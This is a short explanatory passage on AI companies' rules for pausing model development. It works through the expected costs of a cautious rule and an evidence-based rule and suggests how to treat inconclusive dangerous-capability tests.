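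Suppose a company will develop 20 models, one of which is dangerous, and each pause costs $2 billion. Before testing, it can compare two rules for when to pause. Pausing whenever it can't rule out danger would catch 95% of dangerous models but also stop 10% of safe ones. Waiting for clear evidence would catch 60% of dangerous models and stop 1% of safe ones.

| When the company pauses | Chance of catching the dangerous model | Expected pauses | Expected cost |
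|---|---|---|---|
| When it can't rule out danger | 95% | 2.85 | $5.7 billion |
| When it has clear evidence | 60% | 0.79 | $1.6 billion |

The cautious rule costs about $4.1 billion more and raises the chance of catching the dangerous model by 35 percentage points. It is worth the money if releasing that model would do more than about $12 billion in harm. But if there were only 1 chance in 1,000 that any of the 20 models was dangerous, the harm would have to exceed about $10 trillion. Extinction would exceed that amount, but most disasters wouldn't, so people who disagree about the rule may do so because they disagree about how likely an irreversible harm is.

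About two in three pauses under the cautious rule would be false alarms. The company should announce this at the start, or the first false alarm may discredit the rule.

The standard also has to cover unclear results, because those were Anthropic's main difficulty. A company could decide that if a test is still inconclusive after 60 days, it will treat the model as dangerous until someone shows otherwise. Weak evidence could be enough for less disruptive measures, such as cutting off internet access, but halting training would require stronger evidence. The company should also say what evidence it would need to end any pause.
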